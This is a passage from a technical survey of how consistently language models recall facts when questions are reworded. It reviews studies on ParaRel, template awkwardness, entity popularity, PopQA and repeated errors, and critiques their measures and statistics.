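A name can also suggest an answer without containing it. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) filled ParaRel templates with the names of invented people and gave them to GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. The models can't have learned facts about these people, but the researchers still collected more than 8,000 predictions from each model that ranked in its top three under at least five wordings. Some predictions follow from the name, as when a model makes Kye Ji-Su a citizen of South Korea, and others follow from the template. The total doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers were looking for such cases. Ranking in the top three is also easier than ranking first each time. Still, the predictions show that a model can be stable across wordings when it has no fact to recall.

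In 2020, before ParaRel, Poerner and colleagues attributed BERT's performance on factual tests to entity names that make the answer easy to guess, according to *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022).

For twelve of the 30 relations, the list of possible answers includes some that overlap in meaning or differ in level of detail. The list for birthplaces contains Glasgow and Scotland, the one for fields of work contains biology and science, and the one for religions contains Christian, Christianity and Catholicism. Exact matching treats all of these as different answers.

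BERT-large scored 16 points lower on relations with overlapping answer options than on those without, and LLaMA-65B scored 7 points lower. The two groups contain different relations, so part of the gap may come from harder facts, such as where people died or companies were founded. Atlas-large, which looks up Wikipedia passages, scored about the same with overlapping options (78%) as without (77%). Rescoring the same answers with Glasgow and Scotland counted as compatible would give a fairer estimate of the effect of overlap.

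Even if the whole gap between relations with and without overlapping options were an artefact, it would explain little of the spread in consistency. Based on the published means and standard deviations, it accounts for about 11% of the variance among relations for BERT-large and 5% for LLaMA-65B. BERT-large's scores have a standard deviation of 23 points among the 18 relations without overlapping options, the same as among all 30.

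Some objects are awkward in the sentence, as in "Solar Mass is named after Sun", which needs "the Sun". Hagström and colleagues suggest that models may favour a fluent sentence over a true one. Consistency was lower for facts with awkward objects, by 14 points in BERT-large and 25 in LLaMA-65B, so the larger model was no less affected. But the result comes from only three relations ("specializes in", "named after" and "part of"), and the facts with awkward objects may also be harder.

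Six relations have awkward templates that few people would write, such as "[X] died at [Y]" for a city or "[X] is [Y] citizen", which produces "is France citizen". Within these relations, LLaMA-65B's answers matched for 77% of pairs when neither template was awkward and 62% when one was. Because this comparison is within the same relations, it is a better guide to the effect of wording than a comparison between different relations.

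The 39% for pairs in which both templates are awkward is probably too low. Its published standard deviation is 69 points, but six scores between 0% and 100% with that average can't have a standard deviation above about 50. The likely cause is citizenship, one of the six relations, which has only one awkward template and therefore no such pairs. If the calculation entered −1 for the missing score instead of leaving it out, that would explain both the low average and the impossible standard deviation. The other five relations would then average about 67% for LLaMA-65B and 58% for BERT-large, higher than the scores for pairs with one awkward template.

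If that is right, the models were least consistent when one wording was natural and the other wasn't. Two awkward wordings often resemble each other ("died at", "passed away at"), so they may lead a model to the same answer. The effect of awkward templates would then be about 15 points for LLaMA-65B rather than 38.

### Syntax and added information

Natural wordings can also produce different answers. Elazar and colleagues picked out pairs of templates that used the same words in different grammatical structures, and BERT-large's answers matched for 67.5% of them. For pairs that also shared the same structure and differed only in such things as tense or word order, 78.7% matched, so about one pair in five disagreed after a very small change. The two figures come from different sets of templates, so the difference between them is only a rough guide to the effect of syntax.

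ParaRel varies the wording more for some relations than for others, which can affect comparisons between them. In the UniArk paper, Yang and colleagues tested their models on ParaRel and on ParaTrex, a set of 1,526 more varied templates that they produced with GPT-3.5. BERT-large scored 71.3% on ParaRel and 62.9% on ParaTrex with UniArk's training, and 65.2% and 53.4% with ordinary training. The models and relations were the same, so the change in wording alone lowered the average by 8 to 12 points.

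One solution is to give every relation the same sentence frame. Linzbach, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024) did this for LAMA's relations in *Dissecting Paraphrases*, and varied syntax and information separately. Their simple prompt has the form "Paris is the capital of ___". They added the type of the subject, the object, or both, using either a clause ("Paris is a city and is the capital of ___") or an appositive, a noun phrase next to the name ("The city Paris is the capital of ___").

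Linzbach and colleagues tested the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and Luke, a model built on RoBERTa. RoBERTa got 6,105 facts right with the simple prompt. Of these, it also got 4,891 (80%) right under all three prompts with added clauses, but only 3,281 (54%) under all three with appositives. For BERT and Luke, the figures were 78% to 79% with clauses and 51% with appositives. Both forms added equivalent information, so the difference of about 26 points comes from syntax. The researchers suggest two possible reasons: appositives are rarer in training text, and an appositive giving the object's type separates the blank the model must fill from the words that express the relation.

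The prompts with one added type use whichever type word made the correct answer most probable, so ordinary rewordings might preserve fewer facts. Added types also give the model information that a strict paraphrase wouldn't. Still, a comparison between relations can depend heavily on the prompt, even when all relations share a frame. With the simple prompt, BERT-base got 44% of facts right in 1-1 relations and 29% in N-1 relations. Adding a clause with the subject's type raised these figures to 64% and 33%, widening the gap from 16 points to 31. These figures measure accuracy, not consistency, and the 1-1 group has only two relations, but they give reason not to treat the gap under any one wording as the difference in knowledge.

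### How much of the spread reflects knowledge

Elazar and colleagues also split the facts by whether BERT-large got them right under at least one wording. Its consistency was 65% on facts it got right at least once and 48% on facts it never got right. So it was more consistent on facts it showed no sign of having learned than on "owned by" facts overall. Hagström and colleagues found the same tendency in larger models. LLaMA-65B's consistency was 73% on facts it got right at least once and 50% on facts it never got right, and the second figure was about the same for LLaMA-13B.

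Even among the facts that BERT-large got right at least once, its consistency varied between relations with a standard deviation of 24 points. If getting a fact right once counts as knowing it, the number of known facts can't explain most of the spread. It might explain more under a stricter definition, since one correct answer in eight or nine attempts may be luck. Accuracy and consistency are strongly correlated, but some of that correlation may come from the test, because both can rise with a helpful name or fall with an awkward template.

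Agreement across wordings seems to be a better sign of knowledge in newer models. Kissling and colleagues tested this on BEAR, which has balanced sets of answers, so a model gains little by favouring a common object. They treated the share of five wordings that supported the chosen answer as the probability that it was right. They calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better.

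BERT-large scored 0.310, worse than the score of about 0.156 (0.19 × 0.81, with rounding) it would have got by stating its overall accuracy of 19% every time. Its agreement was therefore misleading when taken at face value. Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model with an accuracy of 62%, scored 0.110, better than the 0.235 or so it would have got by the same method, and its agreement did help to separate right answers from wrong ones. Kissling and colleagues nonetheless got better results by also using the probabilities the model gave to its answers, and concluded that agreement alone isn't enough.

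For BERT-large on ParaRel, a difference of 10 or 15 points between two relations is therefore weak evidence of a difference in knowledge, because names, answer lists and templates can each produce a gap of that size. The 48-point gap between capitals and owners is harder to explain by these factors. Hagström and colleagues list two relations about capitals, and one of them has awkward templates such as "[Y]'s capital is [X]", which should lower its score. They don't list "owned by" as having awkward templates, awkward objects or overlapping options, and names that contain the answer would only raise the score for "owned by".

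The 92% is good evidence that BERT-large had learned many capitals. The 44% is weaker evidence that it had learned little about owners, because companies are sold and its training text may have included different owners for the same company.

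## Popular and rare entities

Many studies have found that language models of very different sizes answer questions about famous people, places and works more accurately than questions about obscure ones. There is much less evidence that models are also more consistent about famous entities when questions are reworded. Accuracy alone can't show this, because a model can be consistently wrong. A direct test needs to vary both the popularity of the entities and the wording of the questions. Few studies have done this, and the most detailed one, from 2024, found signs that models are less consistent about famous entities.

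### Ways to measure popularity

Ideally, researchers would count how often a model's training text states each fact. This is expensive, and outsiders can't do it when a company keeps its training text private. Most therefore rely on an entity's page views, links, mentions in training text, or the number of facts Wikidata lists about it. Page views are quick to collect, but interest in an entity changes over time. The Wikidata count depends partly on how thoroughly contributors have covered the subject. Mentions in training text are closest to what the model learned from, but they are hard to find.

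Searching for a name misses passages that call the entity something else and returns passages about other things with the same name. Entity linking software is designed to identify which entity each name in a text refers to. In *LMEnt* (2025), a search based on entity linking found at least 20 more correct passages than a name search in 40% of cases for entities of medium popularity. The advantage was usually smaller for the most popular entities, but the middle and lowest popularity groups together make up 99.7% of the entities in Wikipedia.

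Even an exact count of a subject's mentions wouldn't show how often the text covers a particular fact about it. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) therefore counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. Counts of the subject alone or the answer alone also predicted accuracy across all questions, but not among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. Models seem to be more accurate on famous subjects mainly because those subjects appear with more of their answers.

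Popularity can even be a disadvantage. *Why Do Neural Language Models Still Need Commonsense Knowledge* (2022) compares facts whose subject and object appeared together equally often. BERT and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, did better when the subject was rarer. This may be because other facts about a popular subject compete with the one being tested. If 50 documents mention both the subject and its object, they make up half of the documents that mention a subject found in 100, but only 0.05% for a subject found in 100,000.

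The frequency of the answer can matter too. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) tests models damaged by compression on questions about capitals. The popularity of the place in the question had no effect once the frequency of the answer was held constant. An apparent effect of the subject's popularity may therefore come from how common the answer is, or from how often the fact itself is mentioned.

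### Accuracy on rare entities

Mallen, Asai and colleagues built the PopQA test for *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) because existing question sets dealt mostly with famous subjects. PopQA has about 14,000 questions on facts from Wikidata, covering 16 relations with one template each, such as "Who was the director of [subject]?" They measured a subject's popularity by its monthly page views and accepted any answer that Wikidata lists as correct.

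The ten models tested came from the GPT-Neo, OPT and GPT-3 families. The GPT-3 model davinci-003 got about 35% of the questions right, and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model got 25%. On the 4,000 least popular questions, they got 19% and 16%, which implies about 40% and 28% on the rest. Davinci-003's lead was therefore about 12 points on the more popular questions and 3 points on the least popular.

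The effect of popularity on accuracy differed greatly between relations. For directors, accuracy rose steeply with popularity. For "In what country is [subject]?", accuracy was high at every level of popularity, with no trend. Mallen and colleagues suggest that models can often guess the country from the subject's name, and that default answers help in relations such as colour.

In EntityQuestions, an older dataset that Mallen and colleagues also used, accuracy on questions about capitals was high for the least popular subjects, lower in the middle and high again for the most popular. Many of the obscure subjects had names that contained the answer, such as the canton of Marseille-Belsunce, whose capital is Marseille. A straight line fitted to such a U-shaped curve can slope either way, depending on which half has more questions. In PopQA, accuracy on capitals rose with popularity.

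Kandpal and colleagues found a similar overall pattern using counts from training text. They ran entity linking on 2.1 terabytes of text and matched the results to questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. On TriviaQA, the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model from 2022, rose from 25% for questions with about 10 relevant documents to over 55% for those with about 10,000. The counts are approximate. In a sample of 300 documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% some relevant information.

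Questions about rare facts don't seem to be inherently harder, since people given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the sampled questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on those with few, because the first model had also done poorly on them. The second model trained on about 30% less text, so some of the drop may be due to shorter training, but the pattern is good evidence that exposure to relevant documents raises accuracy.

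Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, conclude that failures on low-frequency knowledge have persisted as models have grown. Better training doesn't necessarily close the gap between popular and rare entities. The training method in *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) raised PopQA accuracy in six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, but the average gain was 12.3 points for the most popular quarter of entities and 7.0 for the least popular quarter, so the gap grew by about 5 points.

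None of these results measures consistency. Mallen and colleagues tried several templates and found their results "fairly robust", but overall accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. If a model gets 35% of questions right under each of two wordings, the share it gets right under both could be anywhere from 0% to 35%.

### Rewording popular questions

Bajpai, Masud and Chakraborty (2024), in *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models*, varied both entity popularity and question wording. They tested five of Meta's Llama 2 models from 2023, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used PopQA's questions and wrote nine more wordings for each relation. Each prompt began with 16 worked examples from the same relation. They measured a question's popularity by averaging the page views of its subject and its answer.

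They gave each answer an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one. They measured variety as the standard deviation of a question's ten F1 scores. This standard deviation rose with popularity in the results they show, which cover questions about screenwriters in four of the models. They concluded that models are more sensitive to wording when the question is about a popular entity.

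That conclusion is doubtful because the measure tracks changes in correctness, not changes in the answer. The table applies this measure to four invented films, assuming that wrong names share no words with the correct name.

| Film | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Paraphrase consistency | Standard deviation of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| obscure film A | 0 of 10 | ten different names | 0% | 0 |
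| obscure film B | 0 of 10 | the same name ten times | 100% | 0 |
| famous film C | 8 of 10 | two different names | 62% | 0.4 |
| famous film D | 10 of 10 | none | 100% | 0 |

The measure shows no variety for film A, even though the model gives a different answer every time. It shows the most variety for film C, where eight of the ten answers are the same. If a model gets almost nothing right about obscure films and is right about famous ones about half the time, this measure will rise with popularity even if the answers become more consistent.

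Some wordings also change the meaning of the question. One version of the question about capitals refers to the "primary city" of a country, and another to the urban centre that "holds a central role". Istanbul is a reasonable answer to both for Turkey, although the capital is Ankara. One screenwriter question refers to the "primary influencer" in shaping the screenplay, which could mean the author of the original novel. Such wordings may cause more disagreement for famous subjects, because a model may have information about several Turkish cities but only one town in an obscure district, so it has more plausible answers for Turkey.

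### Internal differences between wordings

Bajpai and colleagues also examined what happens inside the models. For most of these tests, they took the 50 most popular and the 50 least popular questions in a relation, along with groups in between. They made three main measurements:

1. **How early the answer emerges.** They converted the model's internal state after each layer into probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The correct token gained probability in earlier layers for popular questions than for unpopular ones.
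2. **Attention to the key words.** In "What is the capital of Ireland?", the key words are "capital" and "Ireland". These words received less attention in popular questions.
3. **Similarity between wordings.** They recorded activity in each layer's MLP, the part that many researchers regard as a store of facts. In the middle layers, this activity differed more between wordings for popular questions than for unpopular ones.

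Third, Bajpai and colleagues found that the model's internal activity was, surprisingly, less alike across wordings for questions about popular entities, even though the correct token had a higher probability in the final layers for those questions. The activity should have been more alike if popular facts were more consistent because every wording set off the same internal process.

They interpret the result as a sign that the model retrieves different facts under different wordings, and call the resulting strain on retrieval "information anxiety". But the measurement compares patterns of activity, which can differ even when the model retrieves the same facts, because they may also reflect the question's words and grammar. A model may have many associations with a famous country, so that "political focal point" and "chief city" bring up different ones before both lead to the capital. It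 may have so few associations with an obscure place that every wording produces much the same activity.

The number of tokens in a name could also explain the attention result. The score for each wording is the highest attention that any key token receives, and rare names often break into more tokens than common ones, which gives them more chances of a high score. Bajpai and colleagues also write that retrieved information becomes less accurate as popularity rises, but this is hard to reconcile with the higher probability they found for correct tokens.

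They also compared the activity for questions about different relations, such as directors and composers. In Llama-2-70B, the activity was more similar across relations when the questions were about popular entities, which they took as a sign that the model has trouble distinguishing facts about them. The evidence is weak because their statistical test, on one of the model's 80 layers, gave a p-value of 0.097, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

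The internal results are therefore evidence against the explanation that models answer consistently about well-known facts because they retrieve them the same way however the question is worded. They don't show that final answers about popular entities are less consistent.

### Popularity in newer models

*Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) tested newer models differently. It asked each model to list every fact it could about an entity, then compared the list with the entity's Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web documents. Precision is the share of the model's statements that these sources support. Recall is the share of the facts in the sources that the model's list covers.

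For a test in June 2026, they divided 600 entities into three equal groups by their number of Wikidata statements. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Measure | Under 20 statements | 20–49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | recall | 34.0 | 34.0 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | precision | 69.0 | 64.2 | 62.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | recall | 35.4 | 36.8 | 47.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | precision | 37.4 | 42.8 | 48.0 |
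| Llama 4 Scout | recall | 9.2 | 9.2 | 8.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | precision | 46.4 | 43.0 | 43.4 |

GPT-5.4 covered more of the known facts about popular entities than about rare ones, but the sources supported a smaller share of what it stated (its precision). DeepSeek V3.2 did better on both measures for popular entities, and Llama 4 Scout's results barely differed. Each figure comes from a sample of 500 facts, so a difference of less than about 6 points could easily be chance. GPT-5.4's precision was 6.8 points lower for popular entities, only just above that threshold.

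The prompt may have contributed to the fall. According to its instructions, a very popular subject might have 50 to 100 facts or more, and a less popular one only 5 or 10. In another test, GPT-5.4's precision fell from 66% to between 52% and 55% when the prompt suggested much longer lists. The model may be less precise about popular entities because it goes on to state more obscure facts about them. An unsupported statement isn't necessarily false. In the main test of 20 models, the sources contradicted 7% of statements and neither supported nor contradicted another 44%.

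Even the least popular group doesn't contain rare entities, since every entity had to have at least 10 Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters. The popularity test also used a single prompt, so it can't show whether the facts a model lists would change with the wording. In a separate test, the form of the prompt did affect recall, which for GPT-5.4 was 25% with the standard prompt and 12% when the model had to use a fixed list of relations.

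An earlier study by the same researchers, *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025), comes closer to measuring consistency. They had GPT-4.1-mini build a small database about ancient Babylon ten times with identical settings. The model listed facts about Hammurabi, then about each new entity those facts mentioned, and so on. The share of entities in one run that had a close match in another ranged from 49% for entities missing from Wikidata to 72% for the most popular quarter of those in it. For a database about German companies, the share rose from 50% to 81% for the second most popular quarter, then fell to 78% for the most popular.

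This suggests that popular entities come up more reliably, but part of the difference may be an artefact, because entities missing from Wikidata may be inventions or unusual phrases, which are unlikely to recur. The comparison also shows only whether an entity came up again, not whether the model stated the same facts about it.

In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), text placed before a question influenced Pythia-6.9B less when the entity and the answer often appeared together in its training data, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Both this result and the repeated runs suggest that answers about popular entities are more stable, but neither involves rewording a question.

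No study of a 2025 or 2026 model appears to report paraphrase consistency separately for popular and rare entities, but much of the method for doing so already exists. *Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024) reworded PopQA's templates, used a language model to check that the meaning stayed the same, and grouped answers that agreed with one another. This grouping would show that the ten wrong names for film A differ, which the F1 measure misses. A study would have to compare popular and rare entities within the same relation, because relations differ in popularity as well as difficulty. When Bajpai and colleagues divided PopQA into five levels of popularity, only seven of the 16 relations had at least 50 questions at every level.

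## Whether consistency on rare entities tracks accuracy

Models are less accurate on rare entities, but this implies lower consistency only if wrong answers change with the wording more than right answers do.

### Four outcomes

When a model answers several wordings of a question with one right answer, there are four possible outcomes. BERT-large produced all of them in the 2021 tests by Elazar and colleagues, who print these answers to three wordings of each query:

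| Outcome | Query | BERT-large's answers | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| always right | capital of Wales | Cardiff, Cardiff, Cardiff | 3 of 3 |
| sometimes right | maker of the Nissan Livina Geniss | Nissan, Renault, Renault | 1 of 3 |
| always wrong, one answer | maker of Yahoo! Messenger | Microsoft, Microsoft, Microsoft | 3 of 3 |
| always wrong, changing answers | developer of iCloud | Microsoft, Google, Sony | 0 of 3 |

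The first and third outcomes get the same consistency score, so two groups of entities can have equal consistency but very different accuracy. This invented example has 100 facts in each group and five wordings per fact. When the answers for a fact vary, three are the same and the other two differ from them and from each other, so 3 of the 10 pairs match. If the model gets a fact right under only some wordings, the repeated answer is the right one.

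| | Famous entities | Rare entities |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 65 | 10 |
| Sometimes right | 20 | 10 |
| Always wrong, one answer | 5 | 60 |
| Always wrong, changing answers | 10 | 20 |
| **Consistency** | 79% | 79% |
| **Average accuracy** | 77% | 16% |
| **Consistent accuracy** | 65% | 10% |
| **Chance that five matching answers are right** | 93% | 14% |

In both groups, the model gives the same answer under every wording for 70 facts, and its answers for the other 30 match in 30% of pairs, so consistency is 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 79%. If its answers to the 60 rare facts in the third row changed with the wording instead, consistency for rare entities would fall to 37% while accuracy stayed at 16%. Whether consistency tracks accuracy on rare entities depends largely on whether the model more often repeats the same wrong answer or gives wrong answers that change with the wording.

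### Evidence that they go together

Elazar and colleagues found strong correlations between accuracy and consistency, from 0.67 for RoBERTa-base to 0.82 for BERT-large. This means the two measures share 45% to 67% of their variance (the square of the correlation).

These correlations compare relations, and the pattern among entities within a relation can be the opposite. Suppose a model is 90% consistent on the capitals of famous places and 95% on those of obscure places, and 40% consistent on the owners of famous companies and 50% on those of obscure companies. Suppose it is also more accurate about famous subjects in both relations, and more accurate about capitals than owners. Consistency then rises with accuracy from one relation to the other but falls with it inside each.

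Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing, within each relation, facts that a model gets right at least once with facts it never gets right, and then averaging across relations. Hagström and colleagues did this in 2023 and added a stricter measure that counts a pair of answers only if both are right. All figures are percentages of pairs.

| Model | Matching answers, facts right at least once | Both answers right, same facts | Matching answers, facts never right |
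|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 64 | 57 | 47 |
| LLaMA-7B | 69 | 63 | 48 |
| LLaMA-13B | 71 | 65 | 50 |
| LLaMA-30B | 72 | 67 | 50 |
| LLaMA-65B | 73 | 69 | 50 |
| Atlas-large | 78 | 74 | 61 |

The gap seen in BERT-large and LLaMA-65B appears in every model. For LLaMA-65B, only about 4 of the 73 points came from agreement on a wrong answer. So among facts it got right under at least one wording, two matching answers were right about 95% of the time.

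Sorting facts in this way affects the comparison, because a model whose answers vary has more chances to be right. Suppose a model knows nothing and has a one-in-five chance of being right with each guess. If it repeats one guess under eight wordings, it is right at least once for 20% of facts. If it guesses afresh each time, it is right at least once for 1 − 0.8⁸ = 83%. Facts with changing answers would therefore be more likely to fall in the "right at least once" group, making that group look *less* consistent than the other. In the published results that group is more consistent, so lucky guesses of this kind can't explain the gap. Names that contain the answer may partly explain it.

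This is good evidence that knowing a fact makes these models more consistent about it, but only indirect evidence about rare entities, because neither study grouped facts by popularity.

### Evidence that they come apart

LLaMA-65B is far more accurate than BERT-large, but its consistency on facts it never got right is only slightly higher, at 50% against 47%. The two figures cover different facts, because LLaMA-65B gets more right and the ones it misses are harder. Still, both models gave matching answers to about half of the pairs of rewordings for facts they never got right.

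Looking up information can also make wrong answers more stable. Atlas-large, using Wikipedia passages, gave matching answers in 61% of pairs on facts it never got right. The smaller Atlas-base scored 59% with passages and 51% without, although its developers had not trained it to work without them. Similar passages for different wordings seem to lead the model to the same answer, whether right or wrong.

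Elazar and colleagues also tested four models of the RoBERTa type that differed in how much text they had learned from.

| Training text | Accuracy | Consistency | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 11.2 | 37.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 million tokens | 17.3 | 29.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 million tokens | 22.1 | 31.5 | 3.7 |
| 1 billion tokens | 38.0 | 50.6 | 18.0 |

The model with the least training text was more consistent than the next two, although it was the least accurate. It also had far fewer parameters, so the comparison can't separate the effect of less text from that of a smaller model. All three were less accurate than always giving a relation's most common object, which scores 23.1%, so the comparison is among models with very little factual knowledge.

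The clearest separation comes from Elazar and colleagues' consistency training of BERT-base. For each pair of wordings, they penalised the model by

penalty = KL(Q₁‖Q₂) + KL(Q₂‖Q₁)

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the probabilities it gives to the candidate answers under the two wordings, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The penalty is zero whenever the two sets are identical, even if the right answer has a low probability in both. A model can therefore avoid it by ignoring the subject and always giving the same answer.

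The penalty alone raised consistency but sharply reduced accuracy, and consistent accuracy fell from 27.3% to 9.1%. Adding ordinary gap-filling training on sentences stating true facts raised consistent accuracy to 33.2%. Even this version did no better than the original model on reworded questions from SQuAD, a reading comprehension test.

### Errors that repeat

Newer studies of stable errors usually repeat one wording many times instead of changing it. Models normally choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model answers wrongly with the randomness switched off and 15 random samples all mean the same thing as that answer. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. Errors that varied between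 samples were much rarer in larger models, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common, so they made up a bigger share of the larger models' errors.

Checks that rely on agreement fail on these errors. One such check, semantic entropy, groups a model's sampled answers by meaning and rates them as more suspect the more their meanings vary. Its performance is measured by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so 50% is chance. Across four models, it scored 82% to 92% on errors that varied between samples and 36% to 54% on self-consistent errors. The low scores are almost inevitable, because Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors for their lack of variation.

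An error that a model repeats when the same prompt is resampled may still change when the prompt is reworded, because an answer can be very probable under one wording and much less probable under another. The number of self-consistent errors therefore doesn't show how many facts belong to the third outcome.

Two studies relate confident errors to the popularity of the entity in the question. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models of 7 to 14 billion parameters before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It counted a wrong answer as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. These errors were 10 to 35 times as common after the training. On PopQA, they were most frequent for subjects with 10 to 10,000 page views a month, which includes many obscure entities but not the least viewed.

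When Huang and colleagues sampled these questions ten more times, 68.4% of the errors repeated the same false name. Much of that repetition follows from their sampling settings, which exclude the least likely words, up to about 10% of the total probability, so a word with a probability of 90% or more is always chosen. Their counts also need caution because their accuracy figures conflict. In the main results, assistant training lowers Mistral-7B's accuracy from 52% to 42%, but the separate figures for PopQA and TriviaQA imply a rise from 36% to 48%.

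Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked models including GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-32B to name the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured an entity's popularity by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover it. After controlling for the popularity of the model's answer and how often it appears alongside the subject, they found that models were nearly as confident in wrong answers about obscure subjects as in those about better-known ones. The correlations between the subject's popularity and confidence in wrong answers were between −0.01 and 0.11 for films and songs, and about 0.16 for basketball players.

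GPT-3.5's wrong birthplaces were also concentrated in few cities. Only 13% of them were distinct, compared with 79% of the wrong directors and 82% of the wrong performers. The wrong birthplaces had a median popularity of 186 language editions, against 75 for the correct ones, which suggests that the model defaults to big cities. The repetition alone is weaker evidence of this, because many players do come from the same cities and correct answers would repeat too. For films, the wrong directors were less popular than the correct ones, with medians of 5 and 21. A model that defaults to a big city could easily give the same answer when a question is reworded, but Ni and colleagues used only one wording per relation, so their results can't show whether this happens.

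*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports a similar bias toward popular options in multiple-choice questions. When the right option was "None of the above", models chose it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty. This helps explain why a model names a city without knowing whether it is right, but not whether it will name the same city when the question is reworded.

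### Right answers that change under rewording

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, studied the difference between the first two outcomes. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to reword questions, rewarding it when a rewording kept the meaning but led Qwen2.5-3B to a wrong answer. They tested its rewordings on other models, using only questions each model had first answered correctly. They switched off randomness in the answers so that any change would come from the wording. The table shows some of their results on PopQA as percentages. The last column combines their figures to give the share of all questions whose answers stayed correct.

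| Model | Right in the original wording | Of these, wrong after one rewording | Of these, wrong after at least one of five | Right originally and not wrong after any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.5 | 8.3 | 17.6 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.7 | 46.3 | 60.8 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6 | 36.5 | 80.9 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.9 | 37.6 | 82.2 | 2.1 |

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, was much more stable than the others, but more than one in six of its correct answers still failed under at least one rewording. These rates overstate the effect of ordinary rewording, because the generator had learned to find difficult wordings. Lucky guesses also raise the rates, because a question enters the test once a model guesses it right, and the model's next guess may well be wrong. This matters most for models that get few questions right.

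A few failures may come from rewordings that change the meaning. Yu and colleagues used another language model to exclude such cases. That model accepted 87% of rewordings on TruthfulQA, while human annotators accepted 83% of a sample.

They also trained Qwen3-8B on difficult rewordings paired with the correct answers. They then tested it with up to eight rewordings of each question and reported how many questions it got right every time and how many at least once. Those figures give the share of questions with each outcome, except that the two kinds of consistent failure fall into one row:

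| Outcome | PopQA, before | PopQA, after | SimpleQuestions, before | SimpleQuestions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always right | 3.8% | 8.1% | 6.1% | 16.9% |
| sometimes right | 20.5% | 15.0% | 32.2% | 18.5% |
| never right | 75.7% | 77.0% | 61.7% | 64.6% |

The training more than doubled the share of questions the model answered correctly under every wording, but slightly reduced the share it answered correctly under at least one. So it mostly made the model more reliable on questions it could already answer under some wordings. Accuracy didn't collapse as it had in BERT-base, because the training rewarded correct answers rather than mere agreement between answers.

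For about three-quarters of the PopQA questions, the model never gave a correct answer. Its consistency on PopQA therefore depends mainly on whether it repeats one wrong answer or switches between several. Yu and colleagues don't report which it does, and they don't separate popular subjects from rare ones.

Changing the context of a question can have a similar effect to rewording it. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested models including Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-27B. They took questions that a model answered correctly every time and put them in new settings, such as a request from a child with a school project. Some of the answers became wrong, and in 10% to 40% of those errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. *HACK* (2025) distinguishes such errors from confident errors that occur because the model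 lacks the right information, but a user who sees only one confident wrong answer can't tell which kind it is.

A model's confidence that a given statement is true can also change when the statement is reworded. Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, gave Falcon and Mistral models true and false statements, with about eight paraphrases of each. They trained a small classifier to estimate, from each model's internal activity, the probability that a statement was true. For many facts this probability barely changed between paraphrases, but for many others its standard deviation reached as much as 0.5, which is roughly what happens when half the paraphrases score near 0 and half near 1.

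The classifier separated true statements from false ones about equally well with each set of paraphrases, so its average performance doesn't reflect these shifts. The researchers also used PopQA, which includes page views, but left the link between popularity and confidence to future work.

### What agreement can tell a user

Judging roughly from LLaMA-65B's match rates of 73% and 50%, two matching answers multiply the odds that the model gets a fact right under at least one wording by 73/50, or about 1.5. If the model gets 80% of the facts about some famous entities right under at least one wording, a match raises the probability for a given fact from 80% to 85%. If it gets only 20% right for some rare entities, a match raises the probability from 20% to 27%.

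This calculation assumes that match rates are the same for both groups of entities, but no study appears to have measured them separately. If models often repeat default answers for rare entities, a match is even weaker evidence that the answer is correct. Further matches add less evidence than they would if the answers were independent, because a misleading name or a strong default can affect the answers to every wording.

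Direct tests of whether agreement among a model's answers predicts their correctness give mixed results. Mahaut and colleagues asked each PopQA question in one wording and sampled ten answers. For nearly all of their eight models, agreement among the samples predicted correctness no better than chance, or only slightly better. Kissling and colleagues found agreement across wordings to be a more useful predictor for Llama-3.1-8B, but they gave the model fixed lists of answers.

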